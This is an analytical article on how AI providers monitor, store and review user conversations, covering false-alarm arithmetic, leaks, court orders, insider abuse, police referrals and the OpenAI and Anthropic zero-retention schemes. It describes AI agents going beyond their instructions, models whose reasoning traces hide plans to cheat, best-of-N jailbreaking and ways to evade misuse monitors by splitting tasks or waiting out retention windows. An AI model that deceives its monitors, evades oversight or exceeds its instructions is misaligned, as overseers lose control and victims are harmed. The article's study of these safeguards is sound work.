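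A trace containing a plan to cheat is therefore a strong reason to investigate, but a clean trace is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An inspector who treated clean traces as proof of safety would rely on them most just as they became less informative.

Access to reasoning traces is also unusually concentrated. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares what AI companies offer their customers, OpenAI supplies summaries of its models' reasoning but not the raw text, and some of Anthropic's newest models omit the reasoning by default. One motive is to stop competitors from training their own models on it. As a result, a bank often can't check the reasoning of its own AI agent, and only the developer can. A trace may also repeat what the user typed, so a company that deletes prompts but stores reasoning may still hold much of what the prompts contained.

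### False alarms

In a hypothetical example, people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and 100 of these are dangerous. A classifier catches 99% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it finds 99 dangerous conversations and also flags about 100,000 harmless ones.

The chance that a flagged conversation is dangerous is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

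where p is the share of conversations that are dangerous (one in a million), s is the share of those that the classifier catches (0.99) and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags (0.001). The result is about 0.001, or roughly one in a thousand. The classifier has made a flagged conversation nearly a thousand times more suspicious than an average one, but it started from such a low base that the suspicion is still almost always wrong.

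No company could fairly ban 100,000 people a day on that evidence, let alone report them to the police. Somebody has to decide which alarms are real, most obviously by reading the conversations. At five minutes per conversation, this would take more than 1,000 people reading for eight hours a day. The false alarms would fall mostly on nurses, security researchers and crime novelists, whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones. If false alarms were random instead, a person who had three conversations a day would trigger about one a year.

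Anthropic staff cannot read stored business conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can read them in some cases, such as after an automated flag. Under a rule like this, the false-alarm rate largely determines how many innocent people have their conversations read.

A second classifier can reduce the number of false alarms. If it dismissed 95% of them and kept nearly all the true alarms, about 5,000 false alarms would remain, or around 50 for each real one. Doing much better would be hard because the second classifier is likely to make the same mistakes as the first, such as flagging a toxicologist's questions. To get as many true alarms as false ones, the whole system would need to flag only about one harmless conversation in a million.

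Real systems may come close to that. Anthropic's search of its contractors' transcripts flagged only 62 from about 133 million exchanges. But a short list is reassuring only if the classifier missed little, which is very hard to check. In the invented example, the classifier misses one dangerous conversation a day, so reviewers sampling unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 100 million to expect to find it.

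Companies can also reduce the work by examining less traffic. When Anthropic monitors its own internal traffic, software filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to human researchers. The software examines all traffic of some types, but ai.rud.is reports that it examined only 0.2% of the type that produced the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating.

Human review doesn't remove every mistake. In the second half of 2025, banned users filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3% of the appeals. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because many people never appeal and the people who review appeals can also be wrong.

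The same arithmetic gives the best statistical argument for linking conversations. Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker whose every conversation is dangerous. A single flag raises the odds to about one in a thousand, and a second, independent flag raises them to about even. In practice, flags on one account are rarely independent, since the toxicologist will set off the same classifier every working day. Still, a provider could delete the text, keep only the labels, and count flags per account. This wouldn't catch an attacker who had split the work into harmless-looking pieces, because there would be no flags to count. To catch that attacker, software has to compare the content of the conversations or detailed summaries of it.

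### What could replace reading

Metadata can expose some misuse without anyone reading conversations. Banks look for stolen cards by checking where, when and how much people spend, and a provider can check API keys in a similar way. If a hospital normally uses its key from one city during office hours, and thousands of requests suddenly arrive from another country at night, the provider has reason to be suspicious without reading them. Volume also helps detect distillation. Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one involving at least roughly 10,000 transcripts. Metadata works less well when the misuse is small or the customer's normal pattern is irregular, and it cannot reveal what somebody is trying to make.

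Account checks restrict who can use a dangerous capability. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations. It sells Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more blocking, to a wider group of customers. A provider that knows its customer is a licensed laboratory can interpret a question about pathogens without reading months of earlier conversations. But people with approved access can misuse it, as the contractors with the API key did, and checking identities creates another store of private data.

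A model can also refuse. Refusals are immediate and require no storage or human reader. In the invented example, 100,000 people a day would get an unhelpful answer, which is annoying but much less intrusive than having a stranger read the conversation. However, determined users get past refusals. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. Refusals also do little about work divided among separate conversations, or about an agent that goes wrong by itself.

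All of these measures, including reading every conversation, apply only to models that the provider runs. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its internal numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can download it and use it on their own machine. The developer then receives no prompts, outputs or metadata, and a user with enough skill can remove the model's tendency to refuse.

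The value of monitoring therefore depends heavily on how far hosted models are ahead of downloadable ones. If hosted models can do dangerous things that downloadable models cannot, an attacker has to use a service that may be monitored. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, which is available without Anthropic's restrictions, is already as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, stricter monitoring of Mythos would mostly catch attackers who were careless or didn't know about the alternative, while every legitimate customer would still lose privacy.

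## What goes wrong when conversations are stored and read centrally?

A stored conversation can reach readers its author never expected. The provider may expose it by mistake, a court may order the provider to hand it over, an employee may look it up out of curiosity, or an intruder may take over the system that staff use to read it. Harm can also follow when everything works as designed, such as when a reviewer finds a conversation alarming and calls the police.

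### Leaks

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz looked for publicly reachable computers belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide. Within minutes they found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it, but someone else may have found it first.

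Many more conversations became public through share buttons. In July 2025 *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had ticked a box to make these conversations "discoverable", but probably not all of them understood what that meant. OpenAI quickly withdrew the option. In August *Forbes* reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Pressing Grok's share button created a public web page, with no warning that search engines could find it. The pages included medical questions and at least one password.

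These companies all stored the conversations to run their services, not for safety monitoring, so they would have had data to leak even without a safety rule. But a rule that makes providers keep more text for longer increases how much a single wrong setting can expose.

### Court orders and lawsuits

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's records as evidence of how often the chatbot repeated their work. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep and separately store all model output that it would normally have deleted.

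OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order stopped this for people on its free and individual paid plans, small business teams, and most companies that connect their own software to its models. The order did not affect large businesses on the Enterprise plan, universities, or companies with a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI doesn't store prompts or answers under these agreements after processing a request, so it had none to preserve.

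OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. In October it was still holding some data from April to September because the Times wanted it kept, though it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Someone in Ohio who in June 2025 deleted a conversation about a divorce therefore could not be sure it would be gone by Christmas.

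The publishers also wanted to read conversations. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), they first demanded 1.4 billion. The dispute narrowed to a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only conversations that might contain text from the Times, but the Times refused.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) explains that even conversations without the publishers' text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of "fair use", a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. Wang thought users had enough protection because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of stored logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the lawyers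 could do with the material.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls. According to the National Law Review, Stein answered that ChatGPT's users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, unlike people whose phones the police tap. That reasoning would apply to almost anything a person types into a chatbot.

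In *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, a Times spokesperson told Fox News that no user's privacy was at risk because OpenAI itself would anonymise the conversations. The Times's own reporters showed in 2006 how anonymising can fail. The internet company AOL had published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Within days the reporters had identified one of them, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. AOL's data was on the open web, whereas only the publishers' lawyers and consultants may see the ChatGPT sample, which makes exposure much less likely but doesn't make the conversations anonymous.

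Removing more detail makes the data safer and less useful. When OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, its software had made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation by the judge's rough count. Wang called the result "unusable", and in January OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions. In March she ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs that predated its filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

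In July 2026 the Times and its fellow publishers, filing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked Wang to penalise OpenAI for deleting too many conversations. They allege that it destroyed billions of them after the Times sued, including ones users had deleted, and went on deleting after the May 2025 order. They also say OpenAI had to replace over a million conversations in the sample of 20 million because the originals were gone. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) reports that Wang asked both sides to propose a timetable for written arguments. Whatever she decides, a company that expects to be sued has a reason to keep conversations its users want deleted.

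A company can avoid the privacy problems of storing conversations by not collecting them in the first place. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, criticized OpenAI on this point in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't be gathering all this data.

Courts also use individual people's conversations. In August 2026 *The Washington Post* found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over the previous two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*. The true number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. In one case a teenager sued four social media companies, claiming they had damaged his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his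 ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. He settled with three companies and dropped the case against the fourth. A partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan said the messages had not affected the outcome.

Conversations with a chatbot generally lack the legal confidentiality of conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Deleting the provider's copy wouldn't always protect them, because the police can often search a suspect's phone instead. Government requests to providers are few but growing. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

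### Insiders

In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency (NSA) told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's interception systems. Many looked up partners or former partners. One man monitored the phones of nine women over about five years. Another, on his first day with access, looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend.

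A foreign government can also recruit an insider. US prosecutors said that in 2015 a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts while working for Saudi Arabia, whose government wanted to identify its critics. He left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him. In 2022 a jury convicted a former colleague, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a Saudi agent. Abouammo had accepted a luxury watch and at least $300,000.

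The risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each of n people has the same small chance r of abusing that access in any one year. The chance of at least one abuse over t years is

1 − (1 − r)^(n × t).

If each reviewer had a 0.1% chance of abusing access each year (an invented rate), the chance that at least one of 500 reviewers would do so within five years would be 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. With 20 reviewers, it would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. To get the same result with all 500, a company would have to screen and supervise them well enough to make each one 25 times less likely to abuse access.

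The formula assumes that people behave independently and that the rate stays constant. But staff may copy each other, or a manager may tolerate snooping, and abuses then come in clusters. For the same average rate, clustering makes it more likely that no one abuses their access, but also more likely that many people do at once.

The rate is hard to estimate. If 10,000 NSA staff had access (an invented figure), 12 cases in roughly ten years would mean a yearly rate of about 0.01%, and the chance of at least one abuse among 500 people over five years would fall to 22%. But the 12 are only the cases the agency discovered and confirmed. The formula also counts a glance at one former girlfriend's email and the theft of 6,000 people's data as one abuse each. A company that reduces the number of reviewers therefore still needs to limit how much each can see.

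### Intruders in a wiretap system

Intruders can exploit a system built to let authorised people read conversations. Since 1994, US law has required telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can intercept calls. In October 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had entered the networks of several US companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and may have had access to the systems that handle these wiretap requests.

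The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed much of this in November. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. They had also copied information that police had requested under court orders. By the end of December, US officials had counted nine affected telephone companies. A foreign spy service that can see whom the police are tapping may learn which of its agents are under suspicion.

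The hackers had also broken into the wider networks, so some of what they got did not come through the wiretap systems. The closest equivalent to those systems at an AI company would be the queue of flagged conversations awaiting human review. The queue would be much smaller than the full archive but far more valuable to a thief, because the company's software would already have picked out the conversations about weapons, crimes and personal crises. In December 2024 US officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, which prevents the company carrying a message from reading it.

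### Reporting users to the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police and decided against it.

After OpenAI banned her account, the shooter opened a second one and kept using ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Monitoring had found the dangerous user, but the ban only closed one account and did nothing about the danger outside ChatGPT.

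Survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence. Thirty of the lawsuits were filed together in September, bringing the number of consumer-harm suits against OpenAI to more than 50 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, and argues in papers unsealed on 7 December that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also denies that it had a duty to warn and says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

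The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge such threats, and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. An AI company has millions of users and knows them only through text, and because real attackers are so rare, most alarms will be false. In this case, though, OpenAI had gone well beyond an automatic alarm, since its staff had discussed this particular person.

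OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. It counts more than 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and more than 500 suggestions that the user seek professional help. It also says she complained about the newer version of ChatGPT, said she would switch to another AI model, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. The figures support OpenAI's claim that the chatbot often refused to help. They may also support the plaintiffs' case that the company had plenty of warning, depending on how many refusals came before the attack became likely. If she did switch, monitoring at OpenAI would have covered only part of what she was asking.

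A duty to warn would also affect how much companies read. If the duty applied only to threats that staff had read, a company could reduce its liability by reading less. If it also covered threats that staff should have found, companies would have reason to store everything, read widely and report doubtful cases to protect themselves.

The conversations are now evidence for both sides, and OpenAI tried to keep them sealed. It cited a continuing police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law, and the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that limits when communications companies may disclose customers' messages. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the 1986 law applied to ChatGPT. Her ruling decided only one motion,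 but if other courts go further and hold that the law doesn't cover chatbots, chatbot users will lose a protection that email users have.

Corley ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly, without the names of third parties or specific instructions for making weapons, and left the question of the complete logs for later. The plaintiffs needed stored conversations to make their case about ChatGPT's responses to the shooter, so storing conversations can also help the public hold an AI company to account.

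On 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Florida allegedly told Anthropic's Claude that she intended to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next morning mentioned a new gun and a "last chance". According to the arrest report, as described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic's software flagged the messages and human reviewers passed them to law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident. The sheriff said she told them that she used AI like a "diary".

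Anthropic has publicly confirmed only its general practice, not how it handled her conversation. It uses software and human reviewers to find harmful activity, and normally gives user information to governments only when the law requires it or when it believes disclosure may help prevent imminent death or physical harm. This policy is consistent with the arrest report but doesn't show that the company followed it in this case.

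The woman faces a felony charge of making a written threat, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. Florida's law on such threats covers writing sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", according to McArthur (2022) in *Felony or free speech?*. A chatbot conversation might meet that test because the provider's staff can read it, though a diary in a drawer probably would not, so monitoring could help turn private writing into a crime. McArthur also reports that at least two dozen children in the same county were arrested under that law between the start of 2020 and December 2022.

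Other cases show how much depends on what the police do next. OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user in Palm Beach County, Florida, who had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. The local police found her and learned that he had been sending her anonymous messages, which gave them evidence beyond his chatbot conversations. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. In Israel, prosecutors charged a man who allegedly asked a chatbot how to deprive his wife of her freedom without bloodshed and threatened to shoot her otherwise, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man indicted after asking AI chatbot how to kill wife*. Press reports disagree on which chatbot he used. Zman Israel's *הצ'אטבוט שלכם הוא בכלל משת"פ של הרגולטור* (2026) names Claude, while Israelinfo's *Житель Кацрина обсуждал с ChatGPT убийство жены и был арестован* names ChatGPT.

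These cases are a poor guide to how well police referrals work overall. Newspapers hear about referrals that end in charges, but if officers question an innocent user, such as a novelist, and take no further action, there may be no public record. OpenAI has not said how often it reports users, so nobody outside the company can compare how many threats it has stopped with how many innocent people it has sent the police to question.

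### Do the safeguards work?

Companies that store conversations promise to log who opens them, restrict access to a few reviewers, and delete the text after a fixed period. OpenAI, for example, says that only "a small, audited" legal and security team can access the data it kept for the Times case, but its statement doesn't include the auditor's name or any findings. Organisations with longer track records provide better evidence of how well such safeguards work.

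Logging can catch abuse if someone checks the logs. An NSA audit exposed the man who looked up his former girlfriend on his first day. The man who monitored nine women went undetected for years, until one of them suspected that he was listening to her calls. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that Twitter's managers first heard of the Saudi operation from Western intelligence officials, after the engineer had been looking up accounts for months.

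A company that doesn't log who views its stored data may never learn how much abuse there was. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. One employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. The commission said Ring could not determine how many others had done the same, because it had not monitored who was watching.

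Limiting the number of reviewers reduces the number of people who could misuse stored conversations, but the limit has to cover everyone with technical access. Alzabarah's job at Twitter was to keep the service running, not to review accounts. A company may truthfully report that it has 20 safety reviewers while hundreds of engineers can open the same database.

Deletion is the most dependable of these protections if it happens before anyone demands the data. The May 2025 order suspended OpenAI's 30-day deletion for more than four months but did not affect customers whose conversations OpenAI had never stored.

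### Do people ask less when someone may be watching?

People may also change what they ask even if their own conversations never leak. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of NSA surveillance. Views fell by at least a fifth. News events can also shift interest in terrorism, so Penney compared these articles with others on less sensitive subjects, where he did not find the same drop. Reading the terrorism-related articles is legal, and most of the readers who stayed away were presumably students or people following the news.

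In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches around the same date. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by only a few per cent. Both studies found a decline, but its size differed considerably.

*It's only a computer*, by Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues (2014), reports an experiment closer to chatbot use. Participants answered personal questions from an animated character on a screen. Some believed software controlled the character, and others believed a person did. Those who believed they were talking only to software were less afraid of disclosing personal information, showed more sadness, and tried less hard to make a good impression.

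If the same is true of chatbots, some people who now describe violent thoughts to them would stop once they learned that a person might read the conversation. Reviewers would lose the chance to notice the dangerous ones, and those who were distressed but harmless might lose the only place where they had felt able to talk.

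## Can a provider detect misuse without holding its customers' conversations?

A provider that never stores a conversation cannot leak it or hand it to a court, but it also cannot connect questions a customer asks on different days. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic settled on similar solutions, in which the customer stores the conversations and software searches them for misuse without showing them to the provider's staff. This should work fairly well when the customer is an honest company with a rogue employee or a stolen password. It works much less well when the customer is the attacker. When announcing its system, neither company gave a figure for how much misuse it catches.

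### Zero data retention in practice

When businesses connect their software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days. These logs can include prompts, responses and the labels safety classifiers gave them. Businesses have to apply for zero data retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI leaves their prompts and responses out of the logs.

The terms don't clearly rule out keeping the labels, and labels alone would expose some attacks. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", which Anthropic gives as a reason for storing text, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A count of blocked requests per account could reveal this without any stored text.

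OpenAI still stores some data from customers with ZDR. If a customer runs a long task in the background, OpenAI keeps the response for about ten minutes so that the customer can collect it. It may also keep encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours, which saves work when the customer sends the same long document again. ZDR doesn't cover some features. Files that a customer uploads for later use can stay at OpenAI until the customer deletes them, so a law firm with a ZDR agreement could still accumulate confidential documents there.

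### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began storing all prompts and outputs from its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for 30 days. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn on storage or stay with older models. Nothing changed for people with consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

Many regulated companies accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets another vendor hold its data may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Some rules also allow only staff with the right training and clearance to read certain material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the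 education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its secret questions.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, presenting it as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR). *The Wall Street Journal* interpreted this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The next day, the press reported that Anthropic planned to let customers hold the stored conversations themselves.

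Anthropic announced this plan on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their approval doesn't show what smaller companies want.

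OpenAI began introducing its system in phases on 22 September. EFS entered public beta in late November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that customers can use it on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow. The 30-day rule remains the default. It now also applies to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

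During the transition, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal work. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's August claim that storage was "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks. The company may have judged that carefully chosen customers posed little risk for a few months, or it may have feared losing them to OpenAI.

### One request through each system

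Suppose a thief steals an API key from a bank's programmers. On Monday the thief uses it to ask how a certain login server handles badly formed requests, and on Thursday to ask how to keep access to a computer unnoticed.

In OpenAI's system, a safety classifier first checks Monday's request by itself. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, describes the next steps, based on OpenAI's guide for customers. If the classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index showing where the record is, but no copy of it.

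On Thursday OpenAI's software can compare the new request with the stored one. If the software detects an attack, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert and decides whether to act against the account. The bank receives the full alert and can look up the conversations in its own records. If the bank thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can appeal and may share the relevant text.

With EFS, prompts and responses go to the bank's own storage account, and neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. Software searches a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen passwords or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When it connects Monday's request with Thursday's, it creates a "Safety Case", a report without any prompts or responses. The bank's security team collects the report, reads the original conversations, and cancels the stolen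 key.

Anthropic runs the detection software for customers on its own platform. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's service, Amazon or Google runs it, and all the data stays in that company's systems. In either case, no Anthropic employee reads the text. In its September announcement, Anthropic did not say whether it also receives a copy of each flag or how a customer could contest a suspension.

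| | Anthropic's default rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of storage | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account |
| Text kept | All prompts and outputs, for 30 days | Referred or sampled exchanges, for 30 days | All prompts and outputs, reportedly for 30 days |
| Encryption keys | Provider's; eligible customers can add their own | Customer can add a key that OpenAI needs to decrypt records | Customer's own, if it chooses that option |
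| Operator of the detection software | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic, Amazon or Google |
| Who learns of a flag | Anthropic | OpenAI (category and severity) and the customer (full alert) | Customer |
| Who can read flagged text | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | Customer |
| Appeal | To Anthropic, which has the text | To OpenAI, with any text the customer chooses to share | No procedure in the September announcement |
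| Status in December 2026 | In force | Phased introduction since September | Public beta since November |

EFS has three main parts, all optional: storage in the customer's account, keys that the customer manages, and fully automated review. A customer has to choose all three to get all the protection in the last column.

### What customer-held keys protect

The provider's detection software has to read the data even when the customer holds the keys. In OpenAI's general description of customer-held keys for its business products, OpenAI creates one key to encrypt the data, then encrypts that key with a second one that never leaves the customer's key service. To read the data later, OpenAI's system needs the customer's service to decrypt the first key.

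A thief who copied only the encrypted files would get nothing readable. The customer could also withdraw OpenAI's permission, making the files useless to OpenAI. But while the permission lasts, OpenAI's software can decrypt the text, which it must do to search it. The model also had to process the original prompt in readable form to answer it. The systems therefore limit what the provider stores and what its staff can read, but they don't keep conversations secret from its machines.

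### How much text does the software need?

OpenAI's approach stores less than Anthropic's, so it is better for privacy but may miss more misuse. If an attacker splits a job into harmless-looking pieces and the classifier refers none of them, the software can compare only the pieces that the sampling rule selected.

Suppose the attacker sends k pieces and the system samples a share q of all exchanges at random. The software needs at least two stored pieces to find a connection. The chance that it has them is

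1 − (1 − q)^k − kq(1 − q)^(k − 1).

If an attack is split into ten pieces and the sampling rate is 5% (an invented figure), the chance is about 9%. At a rate of 50% it is about 99%, but the customer then has to store half of its traffic. OpenAI can do better if it refers mildly suspicious exchanges as well as clearly harmful ones, or samples more heavily from accounts that have already raised concern. But it can't reliably catch attacks whose pieces all look ordinary if very little traffic is stored.

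EFS gives the software far more to compare, but it also leaves the customer with a complete record of its employees' conversations to protect. Both systems can only compare activity within a limited period. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't argued that 30 days is the right storage period or disclosed the length of its rolling window. An attacker who waits five weeks between steps could escape detection because a 30-day store would no longer hold the earlier step.

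### A copy that did not exist before

Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, distinguishes between where a compulsory copy is kept and whether one exists. Under ordinary ZDR, there were no conversations to preserve under the 2025 court order in the New York Times case. Under either new system, the customer may have up to 30 days of conversations that it would not otherwise have kept, and its opponents in a lawsuit could request them. DeepLearning.AI's article adds that neither company has addressed whether a court could also obtain those records in a lawsuit against the AI company.

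Storing each customer's conversations separately limits the damage from a break-in. A thief who breaks into one bank's account gets only that bank's conversations, whereas a thief who breaks into a provider's central archive may get those of thousands of companies. The detection software is still a shared weakness, because it has permission to read many customers' stores and an intruder who took control of it might be able to use that permission.

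### The exceptions

Under every retention setting, including ZDR, OpenAI scans images on arrival and keeps any that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can check them and make the reports that US law requires. The purpose is narrow, but a mistaken flag could expose a medical photograph from a children's hospital to an OpenAI reviewer.

OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR for particular customers and models, after notifying the customers in writing, and replace it with one of two modes. Under "Private Retention", formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form on its own systems, and staff can't review it unless the law requires them to. Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe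 risk activity".

This makes the two companies' positions closer than the dispute in August suggested. Anthropic made storage the default for its strongest models and then allowed exceptions. OpenAI kept ZDR available but can impose storage on individual customers. OpenAI's approach affects fewer innocent companies, as long as it can tell which customers to worry about. Giving written notice is fair to honest customers, but it would also warn anyone misusing the models that OpenAI was about to start reading their conversations.

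Under Anthropic's temporary ZDR offer, its classifiers still check all requests as they arrive, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer, for example after misuse. As an exception to its general 30-day rule, Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to DeepLearning.AI's article.

Neither new system covers consumer accounts. OpenAI's Free, Go, Plus and Pro users keep their existing data settings, and Anthropic continues to store consumer conversations. The changes went to companies with the bargaining power to ask for them, and do nothing for the people most likely to tell a chatbot about an illness or a divorce.

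### When the customer is the attacker

In both systems, the customer keeps the evidence about itself. This is sensible for the bank with the stolen key, because the bank wants to catch the thief, and its staff know which programmers should be using the key and are allowed to read the files involved. Wells Fargo's security chief told Anthropic that the arrangement was exactly what the bank had asked for.

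Suppose a criminal gang sets up a small software company and gets approval to use EFS. When the software detects the gang's attack, it sends the alert to the gang, which can ignore the alert or use it to learn which methods to avoid next time. Anthropic's classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but the gang has split up its work to get past that kind of check.

OpenAI's system handles this case better because OpenAI also receives an alert and can suspend the account. The gang still controls the text, however, and might delete the records from its storage or withdraw permission to use the key. OpenAI could detect a missing record from its index and treat it as grounds for suspension. If the index also included a hash of each record, OpenAI could detect that the customer had altered the text, but it couldn't recover the original.

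The main protection against such a gang is the approval process, because both companies offer these arrangements only to eligible customers. A large bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals. Vetting gets harder as more companies join, and Anthropic already lets some businesses that build products on Claude extend ZDR to their own eligible customers.

Even a generally honest customer may be reluctant to report a particular incident. EFS can flag a customer's AI agent that goes beyond its instructions and breaks into another company's systems. The customer would then have proof of its own liability, and its lawyers might advise it to keep quiet. Anthropic's announcement includes no requirement to tell the victim. Smaller companies may not even read the alert, because customers have to provide their own staff to deal with it.

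### What a provider can do with a bare alert

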